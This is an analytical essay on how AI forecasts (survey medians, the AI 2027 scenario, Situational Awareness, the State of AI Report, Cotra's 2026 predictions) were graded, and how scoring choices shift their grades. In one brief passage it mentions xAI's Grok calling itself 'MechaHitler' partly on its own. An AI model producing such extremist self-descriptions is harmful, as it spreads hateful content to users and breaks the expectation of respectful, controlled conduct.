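These are good forecasts for a year in which one score rose twentyfold. But some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%, so about 10 of the 47 points of apparent improvement came before the forecasts. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, so the median forecast may have been nearly perfect partly by luck. The organisers also raised the OSWorld result from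 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

The FrontierMath median combines forecasts made with very different information. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered by then. People who answered afterwards forecast too high a score. A fair ranking compares people who had the same information. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 ranked 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement.

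The survey's biggest miss was revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Roughly $6 billion of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, based on a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The other $8 billion or so came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

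Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, came third in the survey and made the same mistake, forecasting $17 billion. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She noted that these errors were the opposite of those people are usually thought to make, which are underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be. The survey's respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

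The survey's forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings also scored worse after a late decision about one question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because OpenAI had changed how it tracked them. The organisers later settled it as "yes", which raised the average Brier score of the median forecasts on the settled risk questions from 0.14 to 0.26.

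### More people do not mean more outcomes

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across seven questions, 77% of the ranges did. That is close to 80%, but the roughly 900 ranges were tested against only seven results, so it is limited evidence of good calibration. On revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer, and a single unusual year was enough to make many respondents miss at once.

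A much smaller group offers a useful comparison. Early in 2025, three or four people forecast the same questions on Metaculus.

| Question | Median of the survey | Metaculus group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 62.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $19.7 billion | $30.4 billion |

The small group's forecasts were more accurate than the large group's on software repairs and revenue, less accurate on computer use, and about as accurate on cybersecurity. Some of the small group's members may have forecast later and known more. But adding hundreds of people clearly didn't fix the errors that everyone shared, since a larger sample makes the median more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

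### Did people with short timelines forecast better?

The survey also allowed a comparison between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

Those numbers give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.09 for the short-timeline group to a lead of about 0.24 for the other group. Individual scores ranged from around −6 to 2, so either lead would be small. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the two groups did about equally well on these five questions.

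The test provides much less evidence about how the respondents would compare on other questions, because it treats the respondents as the sample. All of them were judged on the same five outcomes, which are equivalent to perhaps two to four independent ones. Surveying 4,000 people would narrow the confidence interval but add no outcomes.

A tie is also likely whenever results fall between two groups' forecasts. Suppose the short-timeline group had forecast 45% on FrontierMath and the other group 35%. The actual result, 40.7%, would have been roughly as far from one forecast as from the other. A result of 55% would have made the first group look much better, and 30% would have favoured the second.

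The groups also had fairly similar timelines. Since 90% of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most people in the "long" group expected them in the 2030s. The survey included few people who think human-level AI is many decades away, so it hardly tested their view.

People with very different AI timelines might still have given similar forecasts of benchmark scores. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Someone can expect high scores and still expect slow change, so the same results could fit both views.

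The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the respondents' median date for human-level machines was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right. It says this "naively" suggests the world is roughly on track for 2030. The caveat is warranted because people who expected a later date forecast the benchmarks just as well.

The same post reports that three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. Those are good results, but they are not a full record of the team because they cover only staff who agreed to be named with their forecasts. Lifland sensibly stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of settling the questions and choosing the scoring method.

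### An expert panel overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions. Many of its forecasts extend to 2030 or 2040, but some have already been tested.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the most optimistic quarter of forecasters gave at least a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less.

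In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. A forecaster who had given 50% for 2030 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 over one who had given 10%.

Other forecasters were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. A median date can't be scored alone, but if the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, their median implies a chance of less than 5% in the first two years. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

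Several of the panel's other forecasts have also been overtaken.

| Question | Forecast | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
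| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time by luck, and because only the best model's score counts, many models had a chance to get lucky. However, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

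The task-length forecasts were for METR's time horizons, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians.

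### Why early results favour fast progress

Grading these questions before their deadlines exaggerates the share of forecasts that were too low. A record score can't fall, so a forecast can be shown to be too low at any time, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Suppose a panel forecasts ten record scores, and five will end above its medians and five below. Before the deadline, three of the first five may already have passed their medians, but none of the other five can yet be shown to fall short. A tally at that point would count three forecasts as too low and none as too high, even though the panel's medians were too low as often as they were too high.

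This affects Todd's conclusion in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI, but it can't explain the largest misses. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score had already reached 94% by September, so no result at the end of the year can undo that error.

Todd suggests that many forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew if the faster pace would last. Forecasters, including Todd, often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the new one continued. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the misses came from one shared mistake and should count for much less than separate failures. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

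AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on January 25, but its forecasts are for the end of the year, so the full results will come only after December 31. One of its questions is how quickly METR's time horizons double. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market on the same question, the resolution rule allows for METR replacing its tasks if the new set is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. At one point, traders were so unsure of the answer that they gave none of the ten options more than 18%.

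Cotra also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably be too low for a second year, though this time the result may well fall inside her range.

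## How have public scenarios and essays about AI been graded?

Tournament organisers write their questions before anyone answers them, but scenarios and essays come without questions, so whoever grades one later has to decide which sentences were forecasts, what would have made each one true, and how much each should count. These decisions can greatly affect the grade, as with AI 2027, which its authors and several outsiders have graded with different results.

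### How AI 2027's authors measure its pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story in which AI takes over coding at the leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. They wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they made the story as quantitative as they could.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the real ones. The grade is a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that the world kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For a milestone that the world has already reached, this is roughly:

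pace = time the scenario took / time the world took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, and the group graded valuation at 44%.

The overall result was about 65%, but that figure depends on how the grader averages the 15 predictions. The last column below assumes that the pace stays constant.

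| Method | Pace | Full coding automation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average by category, lowest version | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice moves the date by eleven months. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so averaging single predictions gives compute almost half the weight. AI Futures Project preferred categories because its main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system. Grouping also makes statistical sense because the seven compute predictions largely share causes. At a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.75 independent ones. The group explained its choice alongside the results, but the method it chose made its own forecast look worse. Someone who thinks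 compute drives everything could still defend 84%.

Observer treated the grade as a delay, reporting in *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) that the authors had pushed the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those dates match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland already held in January for automating coding. At a constant 65% pace, the whole run from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In April, the month the article appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

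### Three predictions with more than one grade

METR's time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on which curve counts as the forecast. The 0.66 figure uses the curve that the authors published with the scenario. They meant each doubling of the time horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but a bug in their code applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. The faulty curve rose too steeply in 2025, though it reached about the same level as the intended curve by early 2027. The 1.04 figure uses a typical run of the authors' timelines model, chosen from runs that reach the scenario's coding milestone on time.

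Readers saw the published curve and could have acted on it, so 0.66 is the grade for the forecast. The 1.04 is better evidence about the theory, but it is weaker than it looks because the authors picked the replacement curve after some outcomes were known. A grader should report both numbers.

When AI 2027 appeared, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was 72%. The scenario forecast 85% by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%. On the closeness part of Meehl's index, this miss of 10.5 points gets 0.895 if the plausible range is 0 to 100. But the best score couldn't fall below 72%, and on a range of 72 to 100 the closeness is only 0.625. Neither value accounts for how a forecast of "no change" would have done. That forecast would have missed by 2.5 points, for a closeness of 0.975 on the wide range and 0.91 on the narrow one.

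Three months later, an outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged the same forecast more favorably. It counted the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in late September with parallel compute, meaning that the system made several attempts and submitted the best one. It concluded that the scenario's predictions were late "by weeks, not months". A commenter replied that if such scores count, the starting point should be the 70.3% that an earlier Claude model had achieved in the same way. On that basis, scores had risen by about 2 points a month instead of the forecast 3. They had risen by only 1.8 points in total over the latest four months, and at that rate reaching 85% would take almost seven more months.

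The same check compared a forecast of 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, with scores on a corrected version of the test. One older model scored 8 points higher on the corrected version and another scored 7 points lower, so a score of 65% on the original can't be converted exactly to a score on the corrected version.

"AI software R&D uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up a company's software research, received an odd grade of 17%. The blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the scenario and took the grade to mean that actual uplift was only 17% of the predicted amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was at the scenario's start.

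Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI speeds up research by 20% today and predicts 40% in a year. A year later, the forecaster decides that the true figures were 3% at the start and 22% at the end. Uplift rose by 19 points, almost the predicted 20, but ended only 2 points above the forecast's starting value, so the multiplier is about 0.1. The low grade is fair because the starting value was part of the forecast, but it is a poor measure of how fast uplift is growing. Nobody observes uplift directly, so the forecaster is grading one guess against another.

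### From 65% to 75%, and then ahead

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026. They estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged, and used 75% for their own projections.

The list of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65% doesn't measure how much AI sped up. AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute forecasts, which had mostly done well. Dropping old predictions makes sense for judging where the world is now in the scenario, but a record of the forecasters' accuracy should keep every miss.

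The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. The survey the authors had named showed no progress, and they wondered whether they should have chosen another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Even if they are right about AI's prominence, the forecast was wrong on the survey it named. They also judged the story's mid-2026 chapter mostly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

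The August update also stated that the group's timelines apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without a government slowdown. The group's earlier documents had implied that the timelines did not depend on this condition, though some of the forecasters had privately assumed no slowdown.

By November 2026, AI progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which the scenario reaches five months later. On this measure, progress had taken 19 months from the scenario's publication to reach a point that the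 scenario reaches in 24, a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's.

Their own August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, even with the settings of its most aggressive author. The old story did better than the newer and more careful model on this outcome. But this is only one outcome, with a wide range around it, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence. People also drew different forecasts from it. The group now thinks AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance below 50%, and complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

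### What pace should anyone have expected?

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its writers expected, so a multiplier below 1 does not by itself show that their forecast failed. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their medians were later. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile prediction for aggressiveness.

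A scenario built from likely steps tends to place events too early. Suppose a project has ten steps that each most often take a month. No step can finish more than a month early, but any of them can run six months late. The most likely durations add up to ten months, but the project will usually take longer. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this problem, and Lifland replied that the authors had combined the most likely next step with judgments about what made a plausible story overall.

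The medians give a rough idea of the pace Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. The story has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Taking the middle of each year, and assuming progress was slower by the same proportion throughout, those medians imply about 59% and 37% of the story's pace. By this measure, 65% was a little faster than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland did.

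Neither of the group's gradings compares the multiplier with a baseline, such as the pace predicted by simply extending the trends of 2024. If that baseline would have given 65% of the scenario's pace, then the scenario's main idea, that AI will speed up AI research, has added nothing to the forecasts so far. If it would have given 40%, the scenario did well. *Checking in on AI-2027* also lacks a baseline, and its author admitted that there were no other forecasts to judge the scenario against. One commenter doubted that even a hardened sceptic would have missed by much more, since the 2025 predictions had not seemed radical. A sceptic expected to disagree with the scenario only in 2027.

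### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model behind the story's dates. Without relying on any outcome, the physicist questioned whether the model was good enough for its forecasts to mean anything.

The model extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. In one version, which had 45% of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next take 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and even an infinite number of doublings takes only:

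4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that it would do so on the same date if today's AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also slow the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right figure. The group conceded that its argument for this kind of curve was underdeveloped, though it has since concluded that it should have given the curve a probability above 45%.

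titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in earlier years, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research 3.06-fold, when the authors had intended 1.87-fold. Fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the median for one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

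The remaining dispute is about what such a model is for. titotal fitted two different curves to the same METR data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal advised against basing life decisions on any such model and recommended plans that hold up under great uncertainty. The group agreed that many curves fit, but replied that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. It argued that someone deciding whether to spend years at law school assumes one, even without putting numbers on it, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.

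That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't make a later success evidence for the model. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the original model will beat the corrected one by a likelihood ratio of 55 to 30, or about 1.8, even though both sides agree that the original contained mistakes. A grader should score the forecast as published and judge the reasoning separately.

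### Counting the hits in a story

An independent tracker splits AI 2027 into 53 predictions and gives each a status. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the nine untestable predictions raises the share to 61%. Leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%, because only four predictions were listed as behind.

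The tracker doesn't estimate how likely each prediction was to come true anyway, so correctly predicting something nearly certain counts as much as correctly predicting something unlikely. For example, AI 2027 predicted that companies would train their models to follow a written specification. AI Futures Project noted in its own grading that this was already true when the scenario was published, and called it an easy prediction. The tracker also uses the group's grading as one of its reference points, so its matching conclusion that capabilities were arriving later than predicted is not fully independent.

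The tracker showed predictions about security and government coming true earlier than predictions about capabilities, a difference hidden by the overall pace. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The tracker's maker matched that level of hacking skill to an AI in the story's early 2027.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) made the same comparison and found many details "scarily close" to reality. FutureSearch's forecasters had worked on the original timelines and had been the most cautious of the group, so they had no stake in praising the story. But some of their matches are loose. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs inside the leading company in 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the US government labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, a decision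 a judge then blocked. Both involve politics turning against safety, but the story describes individual employees, while the label applied to a whole company. If that counts as a match, many other events would have too, and readers can't tell how many. FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many of a story's details were right, and moved its own median only from 2032 to 2031.

Even a carefully worded prediction can leave the grader a choice. AI 2027 said that AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but a footnote excluded cases where users had encouraged the behaviour. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly on its own. The group listed this as a possible counterexample but left open whether it counted.

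### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay got a similar scorecard in mid-2026, two years after it appeared. The grader, who had no link to Aschenbrenner, marked three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in data centres had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner predicted. The grader relied on the earlier driver audit to judge that compute and algorithms were on track, but the audit's data also fitted much slower and much faster rates.

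The one "wrong" verdict depended on how the grader read the essay. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade while secret methods gave American companies a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best open models from China were only about three to six months behind. The grader admitted that the prediction was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay secret. But the grader had good reason to choose the broader reading, because the essay's advice to lock down AI companies depends on it. Better still, the grader stated in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

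The scorecard gave no verdict on revenue. In the essay, AI revenue reaches an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March another evaluator, who could find at most $60 billion, called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially before the deadline. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The grade depends on the month and on whether the figure covers one company or several. Counting revenue as a miss would have changed the scorecard's settled verdicts from three good out of four to three out of five.

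### A report that grades itself

The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts as originally worded, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half.

Credit for partial hits changes the success rate most in the latest batch. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The success rate is 20% with no credit for partial hits, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit.

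One of the five forecasts said that opposition to data centres would become an issue in US politics and affect the results of the 2026 elections. The opposition did become a campaign issue, but under a strict rule the forecast failed because it also required an effect on the results. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still includes it among the report's strongest calls. Half credit is a reasonable compromise only if the grader would also have given half credit had the opposition affected the results without becoming a campaign issue.

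The report rightly argues that a coin flip is the wrong baseline, since most of its forecasts are about unusual events. But it doesn't supply another baseline, and the choice matters a great deal. The table uses the normal approximation for counts of hits, treats the forecasts as independent and counts only full hits.

| Average chance of each forecast under the baseline | Hits expected | p-value of 33 hits |
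|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.7 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 27.6 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 34.5 | 0.68 |

At 30% the record is excellent, and at 50% it is slightly worse than guessing.

With half credit, the report scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics in its forecasts up to 2024, but the geopolitics figure comes from only four forecasts, so the breakdown by subject is less informative than it looks. The report's comments on timing are more useful. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The report was right to keep the miss on its record because the forecast had a deadline.

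### Opposite verdicts on the same years

Todd's main exception to the verdict that almost everyone had underestimated AI was the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although even it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

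AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. In August it listed 12 public predictions. Five had settled, and only one of those had come true. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

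The two verdicts are compatible because they are about different people. Todd mostly graded typical forecasts, such as the medians of a panel. The Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and a prediction usually gets attention by being extreme. If most people expect slow progress and a famous few expect extreme progress within months, then progress that is fast but not that fast will prove both groups wrong. One hit in five is also weak evidence, because if every claim had an even chance of being right, a result that bad or worse would happen 19% of the time.

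The Ledger records only one hit, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting the Olympiad gold medal. It counted the 16% probability from his bet with Paul Christiano as a yes and gave it full marks, but that probability earns a Brier score of 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

Forecasts about the same products can receive opposite grades because of their wording. AI 2027 said that the agents of 2025 would be impressive but unreliable and that computer-using assistants would struggle to find users, and its authors marked this as broadly correct. Altman said that agents would join the workforce that year, and the Ledger marked this as a miss.

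Amodei's forecast shows how a deadline can affect a grade. The Ledger gave it until the end of 2025 and marked it as failed. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. A grader who gives partial credit might call the forecast right for one company and a little late. It looks better still under Todd's allowance of up to 18 months, although this evidence covers only one company.

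The published figures leave a lot of room for such choices.

| Record | Strictest count | Most lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, pace in 2025 | 58% | 84% |
| AI 2027, tracker of 53 predictions | 26% (only "confirmed") | 87% (without "emerging" and untestable) |
| *Situational Awareness*, eight predictions | 38% (3 of 8) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| State of AI Report, forecasts from 2025 | 20% | 70% |
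| AI Forecast Ledger, 12 claims | 8% (1 of 12) | 33% (adding the one marked "on track") |

Replacing the graders would remove only some of this freedom. The Ledger had two language models check its verdicts without seeing each other's answers, and they agreed. This guards against a biased reading of the evidence, but the Ledger still wrote the rule and picked the claims. The AI 2027 team graded its own forecasts and still chose a headline figure near the bottom of its range. An outsider who picks only famous failures can be much less fair, even if every verdict is correct.

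## How should a forecast of frontier AI be written so that it can be scored?

Much of the freedom in grading scenarios and essays comes from questions the forecaster could have settled in advance. Predictions that Ajeya Cotra published in early 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence show which questions those are. All of them were to be judged at 11:59 pm Pacific time on December 31, and by early December two were close enough to settled for a grader to work through.

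### The forecast and the latest figures

Cotra's first prediction is about the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was 154 when she wrote and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of the year was 169, and she gave no range.

The second is her revenue forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, defined as December revenue times 12. Its median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The post describes the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the previous year's $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. A grader has to use the $110 billion she published, even if she meant something higher.

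The index has already passed her median. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record.

Revenue has also passed Cotra's median. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion as of October 31, based on a filing with US regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Together they total $131 billion, and xAI would have to add about $169 billion to push the total above Cotra's range.

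Neither company's figure is December revenue times 12, though. OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. In September, Mills (2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *Scoop*, while the Hindustan Times article's sources put it about $20 billion lower for the same time. The lower figure, about $50 billion, fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports $10 billion for the quarter. If sales grew steadily at nearly 50% a quarter, they were running at about $49 billion a year by the end of September.

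### Scoring the range

The Brier score doesn't work for a range of dollar values, but the interval score does. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Revenue forecasts tend to miss by a multiple, not by a fixed number of dollars, so it makes sense to use logarithms:

interval score = ln(upper / lower) + 5 × (distance outside the range, in logarithms)

Cotra's range has a width of ln(300 / 60) = 1.61. If the outcome falls inside, that is her whole score.

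The multiplier of 5 applies to a 60% range, and it gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit slightly. The width always grows by that amount, but whenever the outcome lands above the limit, the penalty shrinks by five times as much. These effects balance on average if the outcome has a one-in-five chance of landing above the limit, so the best upper limit is the forecaster's 80th percentile. The same argument puts the lower limit at the 20th. For a 90% range, the multiplier would be 20.

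The table compares Cotra's range with a narrower one that she might have chosen.

| Outcome | $60–300 billion | $90–200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2.52 | 3.74 |
| $131 billion | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| $350 billion | 2.38 | 3.60 |

With hindsight, her range was too cautious. But OpenAI's forecast for the fourth quarter was about 25% too high, even though the company could see its own accounts. An outsider forecasting three companies a year ahead had good reason to allow for much more error.

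Cotra's index prediction can't get an interval score because it has no range. Traders answering Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* spread their probabilities over eight bands, and in March they gave 29% to the band from 170 to 175. If the record stays at 174, their logarithmic score will be ln 0.29 = −1.24. For Cotra, a grader can say only that her median was five points too low.

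### Scoring it against the trend

A trend baseline should use only what Cotra could have known at the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record of 154, came out on November 18, 2025, about 1.12 years before her deadline. At 15.5 points a year, the trend gives a baseline of 154 + 15.5 × 1.12 = 171. Epoch AI has since revised that model's score to 153 and estimated the trend at 14 points a year. A grader who used those later figures would get a baseline of 169, the same as Cotra's forecast.

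For revenue, another year of growth like 2025's would bring the total to $145 billion.

| | Cotra's median | Trend baseline | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 169 | 171 | 174 |
| Revenue | $110 billion | $145 billion | $131 billion, without xAI |

So far the trend is closer on both. On revenue, it is closer on a logarithmic scale if the total is above about $126 billion. The latest total is only $5 billion above that, so a small difference in how OpenAI counts revenue could reverse the order. Continued growth would make a reversal less likely. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's rate on September 30 as $71 billion. If Anthropic adds another $10 billion in each of the last two months of the year and OpenAI stays flat, the total will be $151 billion.

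The result also depends on which trend the grader picks. Cotra mentioned hearing from other sources that AI revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5-fold growth, the baseline would be $107 billion, and her forecast would beat it.

The trend baseline also needs a range. If the grader gives it the same relative width as Cotra's, it runs from $65 billion to $325 billion and ties with hers at 1.61. If the grader uses growth of 3-fold to 4.8-fold, it runs from $92 billion to $145 billion and wins easily with a score of 0.46. Both choices are defensible, but a grader who chooses in December already knows how each would affect the result.

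### What two outcomes can show

If errors on the index are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score of 174 is 2.4 times as likely under the trend's forecast of 171 as under Cotra's 169. The revenue figure adds almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 if both forecasts have a spread as wide as Cotra's range. Someone who initially considered Cotra and the trend equally likely to be right should now give the trend a probability of about 71%.

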